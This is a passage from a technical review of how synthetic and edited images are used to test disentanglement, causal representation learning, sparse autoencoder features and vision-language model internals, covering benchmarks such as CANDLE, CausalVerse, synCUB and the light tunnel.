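2. Set the colour dimensions to values far from their current ones, decode again, and record how much the probability changes. Ideally it changes by 1.
3. Restore the colour dimensions, change all the others instead, and record the change in the probability for "red" again. Ideally it is 0.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two changes.

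If the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.05 in step 2 and from 0.95 to 0.75 in step 3, the result is |0.90 − 0.20| = 0.70. The final score averages this over images and factors.

The absolute value is a flaw because it can give a perfect score to a code whose dimensions the tester has labelled exactly wrong. If the supposed colour dimensions had no effect on the colour and all the others together controlled it completely, the score would be |0 − 1| = 1. A low score is clear evidence of a problem, but a moderate score could result from either change being the larger one. Reporting the two changes separately would solve this.

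### The CANDLE results of 2021

Reddy and colleagues trained nine models on CANDLE, and the table shows five of them. "Labels" means the model was also given the factor values for 10% of the images.

| Model | Robustness | Unconfoundedness, 5 dimensions per factor | Unconfoundedness, 7 per factor | Counterfactual generativeness, 5 per factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
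| FactorVAE | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| DIP-VAE | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| FactorVAE with labels | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| FactorVAE with labels and bounding boxes | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

β-VAE looks good on robustness and very poor on unconfoundedness. One possible explanation is that the test forced the factors to share dimensions, since six factors with five dimensions each need 30 and with seven each need 42. But the models had 64, so there was room for every factor to have its own.

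The fixed quota of dimensions per factor may still have lowered the scores. On the full dSprites grid, four models had an unconfoundedness of 0.90 with one dimension per factor and 0.60 with two. If a model stores size in a single dimension, the tester still has to choose a second, which may belong to another factor.

With six factors and five dimensions for each, a single run can score 0.11 only if five factors have exactly the same five dimensions and the sixth has four of those and one other. The score of 0.08 with seven dimensions fits the same pattern. This overlap is hard to explain as ordinary mixing of, say, colour with shape.

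A more likely explanation is that the code contained very little about the object, so the models left out most of the factors rather than confusing them. Reddy and colleagues report that the models reconstructed the scenes well but tended to lose the object, which is small against a complex background. If no dimension encodes the object's shape, colour, size or rotation, the calculation still selects five dimensions for each, and it may well select the same five. This would also explain the high robustness score, since changing an object that is missing from the code doesn't change the code.

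To help with this, Reddy and colleagues gave extra weight to reconstruction errors inside the object's bounding box, which raised unconfoundedness slightly, from 0.24 to 0.27.

These are old models trained with few or no labels. In January 2026 Jin and colleagues reported much closer agreement on their Filter images for a model that had the factor labels and the causal graph. A linear fit from each factor's own block of dimensions explained over 99% of the variation in nearly every factor. But the model had been penalised during training for failing to predict each factor from its block in this way. The result shows that each block contains its factor, but the block could also contain other information.

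### What it means to recover the factors

Causal representation learning has the harder aim of finding the generating factors, and often the links between them, without being given their values. Researchers must first decide what counts as success. A model can't infer that the designer listed size before colour or measured size in centimetres, so success should not depend on those details.

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, give the standard definition. Let z be the list of true factors, g the process that turns them into an image, and f the encoder. The encoder identifies the factors up to a class of transformations if f(g(z)) = h(z) for some h in that class. For size and colour, there are three common classes:

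| Class | Example of the code | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering and rescaling | (−3 × colour, 2 × size) | Order, units and sign |
| Separate curves | (colour³, √size) | Also the shape of each scale |
| Invertible linear mixing | (size + colour, size − colour) | Also which factor is which |

Identifiability theorems give conditions under which a method must recover the factors up to one of these classes. All three codes in the table contain the same information, but only the first two separate the factors.

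The mean correlation coefficient tests for separation. It pairs each factor with a different latent dimension, choosing the pairs that give the highest total correlation, and averages the absolute values of those correlations. R² tests whether the information is there. It is the share of the variance in the factors that a regression can predict from the whole code:

R² = 1 − (variance of the prediction errors) / (variance of the factors)

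Mean correlation and R² can differ widely. Suppose a and b are independent factors with equal variance, and the code is u = a + b and v = a − b. Each dimension has an absolute correlation of about 0.71 with each factor, so the mean correlation is 0.71. But a = (u + v)/2 and b = (u − v)/2, so R² is 1. If a code mixes four factors evenly, the mean correlation can fall to 0.5 while R² stays at 1.

The right measure depends on the claim being tested. For instance, *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) uses the mean correlation to check a theorem about individual factors, and R² for a theorem that guarantees only that a group of factors can be recovered together.

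### CausalVerse

*CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, October 2025) tested such methods on more realistic images. The benchmark has about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos in 24 scenes, including people in furnished rooms, falling objects, robots in kitchens and city traffic. Each scene has between 3 and 129 recorded factors. The physical scenes follow the laws of mechanics and optics. For the pictures of people, Chen and colleagues chose the links between factors, such as one from gender to clothing, arbitrarily to make the data more complex, and they do not claim that these links hold in the real world.

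The number of video frames in CausalVerse (2025) is unclear. The published abstract still gives 3 million, while the body of the paper and the project page give over 300 million. The videos last 3 to 32 seconds. A total of 3 million would mean only about 21 frames per video, but 300 million would mean about 2,100, or at least 67 per second. Counting several camera views of each video might explain the larger figure.

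The main test used three scenes with still images: a cylinder compressing a spring, a ray of light bending as it enters ink, and a ball rolling up a slope.

| Method | What it uses besides the images | Mean correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | The true factor values | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient change | Groups of images in which the factors are distributed differently | 0.58 | 0.91 |
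| Contrastive learning | Comparisons between images | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multi-view | Different views of the same scene | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism sparsity | The assumption that few factors are linked | 0.26 | 0.32 |

The supervised result shows that the images contain the factors and that the network can extract them. Contrastive learning also captured nearly all of the information (R² of 0.97) but did not put each factor in its own dimension. This is consistent with its theory, which guarantees only that it recovers groups of factors. On two video scenes, none of five methods designed for video had a mean correlation above about 0.25.

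### Factors that follow from other factors

Part of the gap between 0.58 and 0.99 may come from how the scenes define their factors. Joshi and colleagues describe an electric circuit in which temperature, resistance, current and voltage can all be measured. Temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current determine voltage, so only two of the four can vary freely. A code for temperature and current therefore contains all the information, but it can still score lower on the usual measures because it has no separate entry for voltage.

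In all three CausalVerse scenes, some factors determine others. In the spring scene, the height and radius of the cylinder determine its mass, and the mass and the stiffness of the spring determine how far the spring compresses, so only three of the five factors are free. Two of the three factors are free in the light ray scene, and three of the seven in the ball scene.

An encoder could put each free factor in its own dimension and fill any remaining dimensions with noise. Its code would contain all the information about the factors, but Chen and colleagues' version of the mean correlation matches every factor to a different dimension, so the dependent factors would have to be paired with noise. The encoder would score about 3/5 = 0.60, 2/3 = 0.67 and 3/7 = 0.43 on the three scenes. The sufficient-change method scored 0.61, 0.68 and 0.44.

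This close match may be a coincidence. The method's R² for the light ray was only 0.84, whereas a flexible regression on a perfect code for the two free factors should predict the third almost exactly. Still, a score near 0.6 on these scenes does not by itself show that a method mixed up the factors. The supervised model avoids this problem because it was trained with a separate target for every factor, free or not.

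### Too few groups and wrong labels

None of the four unsupervised methods had data that met all of its assumptions. The theory behind the sufficient-change method requires at least 2n + 1 groups of images, where n is the number of factors whose distribution changes between groups. With n = 3, that means seven groups, but the test data had four.

Chen and colleagues therefore made a new version of the spring scene with 40,040 images and enough groups, and the method's mean correlation clearly improved. In another test, they used the pictures of people, with the four rooms as the groups. Cutting the data to one room made the method's results slightly worse. Using all four rooms with incorrect room labels made them much worse, and R² fell to −6.8. A negative R² means the regression predicts new images worse than guessing the average, here with nearly eight times the error variance. A supervised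 model still reached an R² of 0.69 with the same wrong labels.

This suggests that unreliable group labels hurt the method more than having few groups does, but the finding comes from one method and one kind of scene.

Other benchmarks are built around a single assumption. *3DIdentBox* (Bizeul, Daunhawer and colleagues, 2023) contains 12 datasets of paired images for methods that learn from two views. Each pair shows a coloured teapot under a coloured spotlight, with nine factors in three blocks: rotation, position and hue. In each dataset, one block is identical in both views, one differs slightly at random, and the factors in the third vary in only one of the two views. Training a method to match the codes of the two views encourages it to keep what they share and drop what they don't. Since the blocks swap roles between datasets, a tester can check whether the method keeps a factor because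 the views share it or because it is easy to see.

Six of the datasets also have causal links between factors. In one, the object's colour equals the spotlight's colour plus noise, and its height depends on the background colour. Comparing these with the six datasets without such links shows whether a method works when factors cause one another. Each dataset has 250,000 training pairs.

Hue and rotation are recorded as numbers from −1 to 1, but both are circular, so −1 and 1 look the same. Mean correlation would understate the quality of a representation that handles this well by storing a sine and a cosine, because the measure pairs each factor with only one dimension.

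### When the scores themselves mislead

Joshi and colleagues tested the measures on codes they had constructed by formula, so they knew the right answer in every case. They found that the mean correlation depends on the images as well as the encoder. For example, the code u = 2a + b and v = a + 2b mixes the factors a and b. Its mean correlation is 0.89 if a and b are independent, but 0.98 if they have a correlation of 0.8, because each dimension then correlates strongly with both factors. In their experiments, mixed codes scored as high as 0.97 when the factors were strongly correlated. A confounded benchmark can therefore make a method look better at separating factors than it is.

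R² did not have this problem in their tests, but *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) stresses that it measures whether a factor is predictable, not whether the code identifies it. If two factors have a correlation of 0.9 and an encoder ignores the second, a regression can still predict the second factor from the first with an R² of 0.81.

Small samples can also raise the mean correlation, since among many dimensions some will match a factor by chance. For a code of pure noise with m dimensions and n test images, Joshi and colleagues derive an expected score of roughly √(2 ln m / n), which is 0.13 for 64 dimensions and 500 images. They also report a score of 0.83 for noise with half as many dimensions as images, and conclude that the ratio m/n determines the score. Their formula doesn't support that conclusion, because it gives only 0.15 for 250 dimensions and 500 images. But their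 advice is still sound that researchers should compute the score of a random code on the same images and publish it beside the real one.

### Learning the causal graph from pixels

Even a representation that separates the factors perfectly does not show which factor causes which. A recording of which dominoes in a row are standing may show that neighbours tend to fall together, but it can be equally consistent with a push from the left or the right. If we topple the third domino and the fourth falls but the second does not, we know the direction.

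In October 2026 Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover*, used such interventions to learn causal graphs from images. Their system knows what the variables are, because it trains on images labelled with their values, but not how they are linked. It works in four stages:

1. Train an autoencoder that has one latent dimension for each variable.
2. Set each variable in turn to known values in the simulator, compare these with what the encoder reads from the images, and fit a correction curve for each dimension.
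3. Find pairs of linked variables from ordinary images, then intervene on one variable of a pair to see whether the other responds.
4. Fit an equation for each variable, and use the equations to predict the results of new interventions.

In a controlled domino task, the system recovered the true graph after 1,800 interventions. When given the same number of additional ordinary images instead, it left six links without a direction. Choosing the intervention targets strategically required no fewer interventions than taking the variables in turn.

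Results on a wider set of tasks were mixed. The table gives the number of missing, extra or reversed links in the estimated graph. Yang and colleagues introduced the CausalVAE model along with the Pendulum images, and Brehmer and colleagues trained the ILCM model on the robot arm and its lights.

| Task | Ding and colleagues | CausalVAE | ILCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes, seven variables | 4 | 6 | 6 |
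| Dominoes, physical contact | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Robot picking and placing | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Balance | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Gears | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Spring | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Seesaw | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| CausalWorld (robot manipulation) | 4 | 11 | 16 |

The new system made the fewest errors on six of the eight tasks, but some of its graphs were still poor. On Balance, which has five variables, it was wrong about six of the ten pairs.

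Ding and colleagues also compared their correction curves with ordinary further training of the encoder's final part on the same data. Ordinary training read the variables from images a little more accurately, with an average error of 11.4 thousandths against 12.9 for the correction curves. But when the models had to predict how an intervention would change the other variables, ordinary training had an error of 10.0, against 5.0 for the correction curves. For interventions stronger than those in training, the errors were 20.4 and 6.5. The comparison covers only three training runs, and it doesn't isolate the cause because the ordinary approach also changed the decoder. Still, it shows that a representation can score better on reading the factors and worse on predicting what happens when one of them changes.

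The system also assumes that the labelled variables include every common cause. The circles and squares whose shape and colour both depend on a hidden coin flip would violate this assumption, because the correct graph includes the coin flip as a cause of both factors, and the system cannot add that third variable.

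## Testing internal features with image pairs that differ in one attribute

The autoencoders in the last section learned to encode images. A sparse autoencoder instead learns to encode the internal activity of another model, such as CLIP, whose training is already complete. CLIP turns each image into an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers, and a single one of these numbers often responds to several unrelated things. The sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as a combination of features, only a few of which are active for any one image:

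z = σ(W₁(x − b))

x̂ = W₂z + b

Here x is the embedding, z holds one activation for each feature, and x̂ is the embedding rebuilt from those activations. Training adjusts W₁, W₂ and b so that x̂ resembles x. The function σ sets most activations to zero. In the TopK variant, for example, it keeps only the K largest. The number of features, called the dictionary size, usually exceeds the length of the embedding.

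There is now less reason to take this extra step, at least for language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits made of the model's own neurons are as sparse as those made of the autoencoder's features.

Researchers usually guess what a feature stands for by looking at the images that activate it most. If those images all show striped bellies against a background of reeds, the feature could be responding to either the bellies or the reeds. Changing only the belly and measuring whether the activation changes can show whether the feature depends on the belly.

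### Making the pairs

Klotz and colleagues made two sets of image pairs for this test from existing photographs. The first, synCUB, starts from CUB, a collection of bird photographs with labels for 312 attributes. They gave the image editor Flux2 a base photograph, a second photograph showing the desired attribute, and an instruction to change nothing else. Each edit removes one labelled attribute and adds another, for example by replacing a solid belly with a striped one.

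The second set, synCOCO, starts from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. Here the editor removed every object of one kind, such as all the umbrellas. The researchers did not add objects, because many additions, such as a car where a table had been, would look implausible.

A classifier trained on the original photographs checked the edits. It flagged a pair if it misclassified the edited attribute in either image.

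| | synCUB | synCOCO |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs generated | 3,063 | 9,000 |
| Share the classifier flagged | 54% | 72% |
| Pairs people checked | The flagged ones | All unflagged ones and 1,488 flagged ones |
| Pairs kept | 2,933 | 2,534 |

The classifier was little help with synCOCO. People rejected 36% of the pairs it had passed, mostly because part of the object was still there, and 37% of the flagged pairs they checked. These rates are not fully comparable because people prioritized rare objects when checking flagged pairs. Every pair in the final set has passed a human check.

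That is not true of synCUB. In a blind recheck of 300 pairs, reviewers rejected 10.7% of the unflagged pairs and 20.7% of the flagged ones. Klotz and colleagues put the remaining error rate at roughly 10%, which is probably too low. Their first review removed only 130 pairs, about 8% of those flagged, so it must have missed many that reviewers would have rejected in the recheck. Applying the recheck's rates to the whole set gives an error rate of 12% to 16%, depending on whether the sample was drawn before or after the first review.

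### Matching features to an attribute

Before testing a feature, the researchers have to decide which attribute it might encode. They do this on the original photographs, treating each feature as simply on or off. Precision is the share of the images activating a feature that have the attribute, and recall is the share of the images with the attribute that activate the feature. The F1 score combines them:

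F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The simplest method picks the feature with the highest F1 score for each attribute. But an autoencoder may split one attribute over several features. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* allows for the same problem when comparing two training runs: *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses up to eight features from one run to replace a single feature from the other. Klotz and colleagues build a group of features step by step:

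1. Pick the feature that best fits the images with the attribute. Their preferred measure for this step, F0.5, gives precision more weight than recall.
2. Set aside the images that this feature covers, and pick the feature that best fits the rest.
3. Count the group as on if any of its features is on. If the new feature doesn't raise the group's F1 score, leave it out and stop.
4. Otherwise repeat, up to a limit of three features by default.

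The paper's formula for the final matching score joins the features with "and", which would require all of them to be on at once. This looks like a misprint, because both the algorithm and the later intervention test use "or".

The choice affects what the method can find. "Or" suits an attribute split into kinds, such as fine stripes and broad stripes. But in the researchers' own example, a striped belly is split into one feature for stripes and another for the belly region. Joining those two with "or" would give a group that is on for any bird with a visible belly.

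### A match that fails the intervention

For each pair, the perturbation score records whether the edit switches a group on (+1), switches it off (−1) or leaves it as it was (0). The average for the groups matched to the added attributes is Δadd, and the average for those matched to the removed attributes is Δrem. Then:

perturbation score = Δadd − Δrem

If the "striped" group turns on in 80% of pairs and the "solid" group turns off in 60%, the score is 0.8 − (−0.6) = 1.4. The maximum score is 2 for synCUB and 1 for synCOCO, where nothing is added.

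An invented example shows why the matching score is not enough. Suppose 100 of 1,000 bird photographs show a striped belly. One feature responds to reeds and another to stripes. An editor then paints stripes on solid-colored bellies in 100 other photographs, about 1% of which show reeds.

| | On, striped bellies (of 100) | On, other birds (of 900) | F1 | Switched on by the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
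| Reeds feature | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 0% |
| Stripes feature | 80 | 0 | 0.89 | 80% |
| Either feature | 98 | 10 | 0.94 | 79% |

The reeds feature has the better F1 score, so the simplest method would match it to "striped belly". The edit doesn't touch the reeds, and Δadd is zero.

The group method does better, but it can include an irrelevant feature. It picks the stripes feature first, because that feature has perfect precision and F0.5 weights precision heavily. It then adds the reeds feature, because this raises the group's F1 score to 0.94. The group passes the intervention with 79%, although the reeds feature has nothing to do with bellies. A tester who wants to interpret individual features therefore has to run the edits on each one separately.

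Klotz and colleagues show a real feature with a similar problem. It was the best match for "sports ball" in COCO, but the four images that activated it most were all tennis scenes, and one had no visible ball. Such a feature would probably stay active if an editor removed the ball but left the court in the image.

### Trained and untrained autoencoders

A score that measures what an autoencoder has learned should be low when the autoencoder has learned nothing. Klotz and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with two baselines, an untrained autoencoder and random activations. On both sets of photographs, only their matching and perturbation scores clearly separated the trained autoencoders from the baselines. The perturbation score was nearly zero for both baselines.

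Three older measures failed. The first, which checks whether the images that activate a feature resemble each other, hardly changed. The second, which tests how well features predict attributes, worked on COCO but not on the bird images. The third, which compares each image's neighbours before and after encoding, was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones.

An untrained autoencoder is a weak baseline, however. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested stronger baselines on language models, keeping part of the autoencoder at or near its random starting values and training the rest. These partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted edits of the model's behaviour, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. Klotz and colleagues did not try this comparison, so we don't know whether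 the perturbation score would be higher for fully trained autoencoders than for partly random ones.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, three of four autoencoder types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although these autoencoders explained 71% of the variance.

### Larger dictionaries

Klotz and colleagues trained autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 features. A larger dictionary offers more chances of a lucky match, so they subtracted the matching score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. The results for CLIP on the bird photographs were:

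| Variant | Corrected matching score | Perturbation score |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | Rises up to 2,048 features | Peaks early, then falls sharply |
| BatchTopK | Peaks at 512 | Follows the matching score |
| Matryoshka | Peaks at 256 | Follows the matching score |
| JumpReLU | Dips at 256, then rises to 4,096 | Roughly stable |

For TopK, a tester who looked only at correlations would choose a large dictionary, whose features respond poorly to the edits, possibly because a large dictionary has room for features tied to a single species. A feature that activates for one kind of sparrow matches "striped breast" well, but painting stripes on a cardinal won't activate it.

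On COCO, matching improved with size for every variant, while the perturbation score eventually fell for all except Matryoshka. Across the autoencoders, the two scores rose together on the bird images. On COCO, they were almost unrelated for group matching and negatively related for single-feature matching. The matching score therefore can't replace the intervention.

The researchers recommend moderate dictionary sizes, which is sensible for CLIP but may not hold in general. With DINOv2, another vision model, the decline was milder, and on CUB's bird photographs Matryoshka did best at the largest sizes. CUB also has only 11,788 photographs. Larger BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries reconstructed its test images worse, a sign that they had overfitted the training images.

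### Side effects and missing labels

Editing one attribute should leave the groups for all other attributes unchanged. Klotz and colleagues found that these groups switched on or off in 21% of cases in synCUB and 12% in synCOCO, which they consider low. Random switches do not inflate the perturbation score, because switches in opposite directions cancel. But at the synCUB rate, a high score doesn't show that a group responds only to its own attribute. Some switches may come from edits that changed too much, and others from features that attributes share, such as a "yellow" feature used for both crown and throat.

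Treating features as on or off also ignores changes in their strength. If a feature is weakly active for a plain belly and ten times stronger for a striped one, it counts as unchanged in the score.

The labels are another limit, because a feature can only be matched to an attribute that someone has labelled. The group matched to "orange upperparts" was also active for birds with orange underparts, so it seems to encode orange but not its location. For "purple underparts", which are rare, none of the top four images showed the attribute. The labels are also noisy. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) found that only 57.5% of CUB photographs of species that are supposed to have a given attribute were labelled with it.

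Testers can avoid editing images by pairing real ones that are as alike as possible. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) does this for handwritten digits, matching each 2 with a 3 so that the total distance between paired embeddings is as small as possible. The pairs contain no editing flaws, but they still differ in details such as stroke width. The method also relies on the model's own embeddings to decide which images are alike.

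### Birds with the wrong crown

SUB, which supplied the list of species and attributes for synCUB, has 38,400 generated pictures of birds with an attribute that their species lacks, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. Given such a prompt, image generators tend to draw an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues therefore generated two pictures in parallel from the same random noise, one of a blue jay and one of a bird with a yellow crown. They tied the two together at first, then gradually let them separate, and discarded the second picture. They kept at most a tenth of the results.

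The pictures test concept bottleneck models, which first predict a bird's attributes and then use these to name the species.

| | Accuracy on attributes, ordinary photographs | New attribute detected | Old attribute correctly reported absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82.5% | 94.0% | 96.8% |
| Standard model | 96.7% | 40.8% | 51.6% |
| Concept embedding model | 81.3% | 45.7% | 87.2% |
| Separate model for each attribute | 79.4% | 0.4% | 100% |

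The standard model scored very well on ordinary photographs, but it still predicted the old attribute in 48% of the altered pictures. It seems to identify the species and then predict the attributes that species usually has. The separate models almost always predicted "absent", which is often right for an ordinary photograph because most birds lack most attributes.

When CLIP and five similar models had to choose among the possible values of an attribute, such as crown colours, they picked the new value 39% to 47% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing and 92% for people. This matters for synCUB because an autoencoder can't find an attribute that CLIP's embedding doesn't contain. Klotz and colleagues allowed for this by also training simple classifiers to predict the attribute labels from the embeddings. The classifiers' matching scores were well above those of the autoencoders, so the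 embeddings contained much of the information that the autoencoders missed.

SUB has no picture of the same bird before the change, so it can show that a model gives the wrong answer, but not how much the altered attribute changed the output. Klotz and colleagues therefore needed new image pairs.

### Collages of objects

An older benchmark, from *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), avoids confounding by design. It has twelve sets of 2,000 collages, and each collage shows four different objects, such as gems, from a list of 9 to 20. If the objects are picked at random, correlation is nearly as informative as intervention, so the images don't need editing. For each object, the benchmark finds the feature and threshold that best predict whether the object is present, and records the accuracy.

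Standard sparse autoencoders scored 0.80 to 0.83, while the paper's version, which builds each feature's direction from averages of real embeddings, scored about 0.95. The gap is larger than it looks because most objects are absent from most collages. If all objects are equally common, a feature that never activated would score 1 − 4/9 = 0.56 with nine objects and 1 − 4/20 = 0.80 with twenty.

The collages are a simpler task than photographs because the autoencoder has exactly as many features as there are objects, a number nobody knows for real images. Klotz and colleagues also object that the collages are too plain to test large dictionaries.

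Another problem for all these tests is that an autoencoder may learn different features each time it is trained. When Fel and colleagues trained a TopK autoencoder on DINOv2 several times with different random seeds, the best-matching directions from two runs had an average similarity of only about 0.5, where 1 means identical. A feature that passes an intervention test in one run may therefore have no counterpart in the next.

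### Changing the feature and drawing the result

Researchers can also run the test in reverse, changing a feature and observing how the image changes. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) strengthen or weaken one feature in the embeddings of the relevant image patches, then decode the embeddings back into an image. In one case, the images that activated a feature showed birds with pale tails, many of them in flight. Strengthening the feature made the tail whiter, which suggests that the feature encodes tail colour rather than flight.

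To test whether such pictures help, they asked a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, which of two similar photographs would activate a feature more. Given examples that did and did not activate the feature, the model was right 73.0% of the time on one set of birds. Adding the decoded pictures raised this to 74.8%. Across eight comparisons of accuracy with and without the pictures, they improved it in seven, by at most 1.8 points.

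The small gain may be due to imprecise control. Interventions on single-patch features moved the feature in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases. Interventions on whole-image features, which Gu and colleagues changed through a combination of patch features, did so in 87.0% of cases.

### Swapping activity between paired images

Paired images can also show which route information takes through a model. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) drew coloured shapes on a white background, in pairs that differ only in the shape, its position, or its position relative to a second shape. They asked a model the same question about both images in a pair. Then they copied part of its internal activity from the second run into the first and checked whether the answer changed.

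A vision-language model processes an image and a question as a row of tokens, and gives its answer from the last one. The last token can read the image tokens directly, or it can read the question's tokens after these have picked up information from the image. To tell the two routes apart, the researchers replaced the activity of the question's tokens in every layer. The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-4B then gave the answer that fits the second image:

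| Task | Drawn shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Name the object | 0% | 3.3% |
| Say where it is relative to another object | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Say where it is in the image | 0% | 89.9% |

The model uses information directly from the image to name objects, while the information it uses to compare positions passes through the question's tokens. But when the question listed the permitted answers, information about the object's identity also passed through those tokens.

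Salazar and colleagues conclude that deleting a route can reveal what a model could do rather than what it normally does. When they stopped the last token from reading the image, the model still named every shape correctly. This doesn't show that the model normally ignores the direct route, because the question's tokens hold a copy of the information. With random noise in place of the image, inserting those tokens' activity from a normal run was enough for the model to name all 400 shapes. Similarly, if a tester deletes a sparse autoencoder's feature and sees no change, another feature may have taken over.

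To determine an object's position in the image, the model used one route for drawn shapes and the other for photographs. Salazar and colleagues suggest this is because a photograph contains other objects, so the model must first identify which one the question is about. The photographic pairs were also less controlled, because for both position tasks the second image was a mirror image of the first, which moves everything in the scene, not just the object in question.

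## How far results on synthetic images carry over

The model that Salazar and colleagues tested used one route to locate drawn shapes and another to locate objects in photographs. A finding can therefore be right about synthetic images and wrong about natural ones. But the usual argument for testing methods on designed images does not assume that the two are alike:

1. Someone claims that a method works on images in general, for example that a heat map shows what a classifier relies on.
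2. A designed benchmark meets the conditions of that claim, and its designer knows the right answer.
3. If the method gives a wrong answer there, the general claim is false.
4. Nobody knows the right answer for natural photographs, so the method has no record of success there to set against the failure.
5. Its users therefore have no grounds to trust it on photographs, at least until they find out why it failed.

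A method's success on synthetic images is much weaker evidence than a failure, because photographs may not meet the conditions under which the method worked. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, conclude that only a negative result is truly informative.

One objection to Step 5 is that a method may fail on rendered images because of something photographs lack, such as odd textures. The failure still refutes the general claim, but it is only weak evidence about how the method performs on photographs.

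### Failures that come from the rendering

*BLEnD-Vis* (2025), a test of what models know about different cultures, compared photographs with images from two versions of the same generator. Llama-3.2-Vision-11B scored 78% on the photographs, 76% on images from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and 55% on images from the older Gemini 2.0. A tester with only the older images would have wrongly attributed the extra 23 points of error to the model rather than the images.

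The objection is strongest for models like this one, which learned mostly from photographs, and weaker for networks trained on the benchmark's own images. The FunnyBirds networks had trained on the cartoon birds, so unfamiliarity with the birds does not explain why the explanation methods failed there. A tester can also give the same images to people or to a supervised model. If they succeed, the images contain the necessary information.

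### The same objects, real and simulated

Comparing synthetic and real images directly requires real objects whose factors researchers can control. Gondal, Wuthrich and colleagues (2019) built such a set-up to create the MPI3D dataset, which they describe in *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*. A robot arm holds a 3D-printed object in front of three cameras, behind black sheets that keep out other light. The factors are six colours, six shapes, two sizes, three camera heights, three background colours, and 40 positions for each of the arm's two joints. The researchers photographed every combination, producing 1,036,800 images.

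They then rendered all the scenes in two versions, one realistic and one deliberately crude. The realistic version uses the design files for the arm and the objects, and its images are hard to tell from the photographs.

Gondal and colleagues trained 270 variational autoencoders, which separated the factors much better on the version of the images they were trained on than on photographs outside their training data. Autoencoders trained only on the crude version could not reconstruct the photographs at all. Those trained on the realistic version usually got the background, camera height and arm position right, but often changed the object.

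*Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (2020) gives later figures for its own model, DEAR, and for an older one, TCVAE. The score measures how well a code separates the factors, and 1 is the best result:

| Learned from | Tested on | DEAR | TCVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic renderings | Realistic renderings | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Photographs | Photographs | 0.96 | 0.58 |
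| Realistic renderings | Photographs | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Photographs | Realistic renderings | 0.56 | 0.34 |

Both models did as well on photographs as on renderings when trained and tested on the same kind of image, so the photographs were not harder in themselves. But each trained encoder did much worse on the kind it had not been trained on. *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback* (2024) suggests that its method did poorly on MPI3D because of colour fringes from the camera and reflections on the objects. DEAR's result shows that at least one method can work despite such effects.

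The choice of method carried over better than the trained models did. Gondal and colleagues picked the method and settings that worked best on rendered images, then tested them on photographs against a random choice. The pick based on realistic renderings won 72% of the time and the pick based on crude renderings won 78%, compared with 50% expected by chance. They report no margin of error, so the crude images may not be the better guide.

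Rankings of recent models carry over in a similar way. *RealityBench* (2026) tested 22 models on matched questions about synthetic images and real photographs. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.68 for reading a tape measure, 0.79 for naming the visible side of a car and 0.63 for judging the severity of damage. In *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026), models agreed less with people about synthetic street scenes than about photographs, but their ranking was the same.

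*SYNCR* (2026) found even higher correlations, 0.86 and 0.92, between models' performance on simulated videos and on two real-video tasks. Correcting for model size lowered them only to 0.78 and 0.87. *SYNCR* cautions that general skill with video could explain these correlations. The same caution applies to all these comparisons, since two models can rank in the same order on synthetic and real images while relying on different features in each.

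### The light tunnel

Gamella and colleagues avoided rendering altogether in their main test. Their light tunnel is a long chamber with a lamp, two polarising filters on rotating frames, a camera and several sensors. It has five factors: the brightness of the red, green and blue light, and the angles θ₁ and θ₂ of the filters. The filters scale the light that reaches the camera by a factor proportional to:

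cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β₀

The constant β₀ stands for light that leaks through even when the filters are crossed. Without this leakage, filters at 60° to each other would let through a quarter as much light as parallel ones. The formula depends only on the difference between the angles, but reflections from the frames make a halo at the edge of the image that reveals each angle separately. A supervised network could read all five factors from the images.

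The researchers chose how the five inputs depend on one another to fit each method's assumptions. The tunnel therefore tests only whether a method can handle how real factors produce an image. For comparison, the researchers built a simulator that takes the same inputs and adds no noise.

They tested three methods of causal representation learning:

- **Contrastive learning** used 60,000 images in six groups, five of which had an intervention on one factor. Its mean correlation with the true factors was 0.89 on simulated images and 0.29 on real ones. Its causal graph had 2 errors on simulated images and an average of 7.6 on real ones.
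- **Multiview learning** looks for the factors that two sets of measurements share. It recovered the lamp's colour from the camera and the light sensors. It failed to recover a filter's angle from the camera and an angle sensor, although the sensor's reading is almost identical to the angle.
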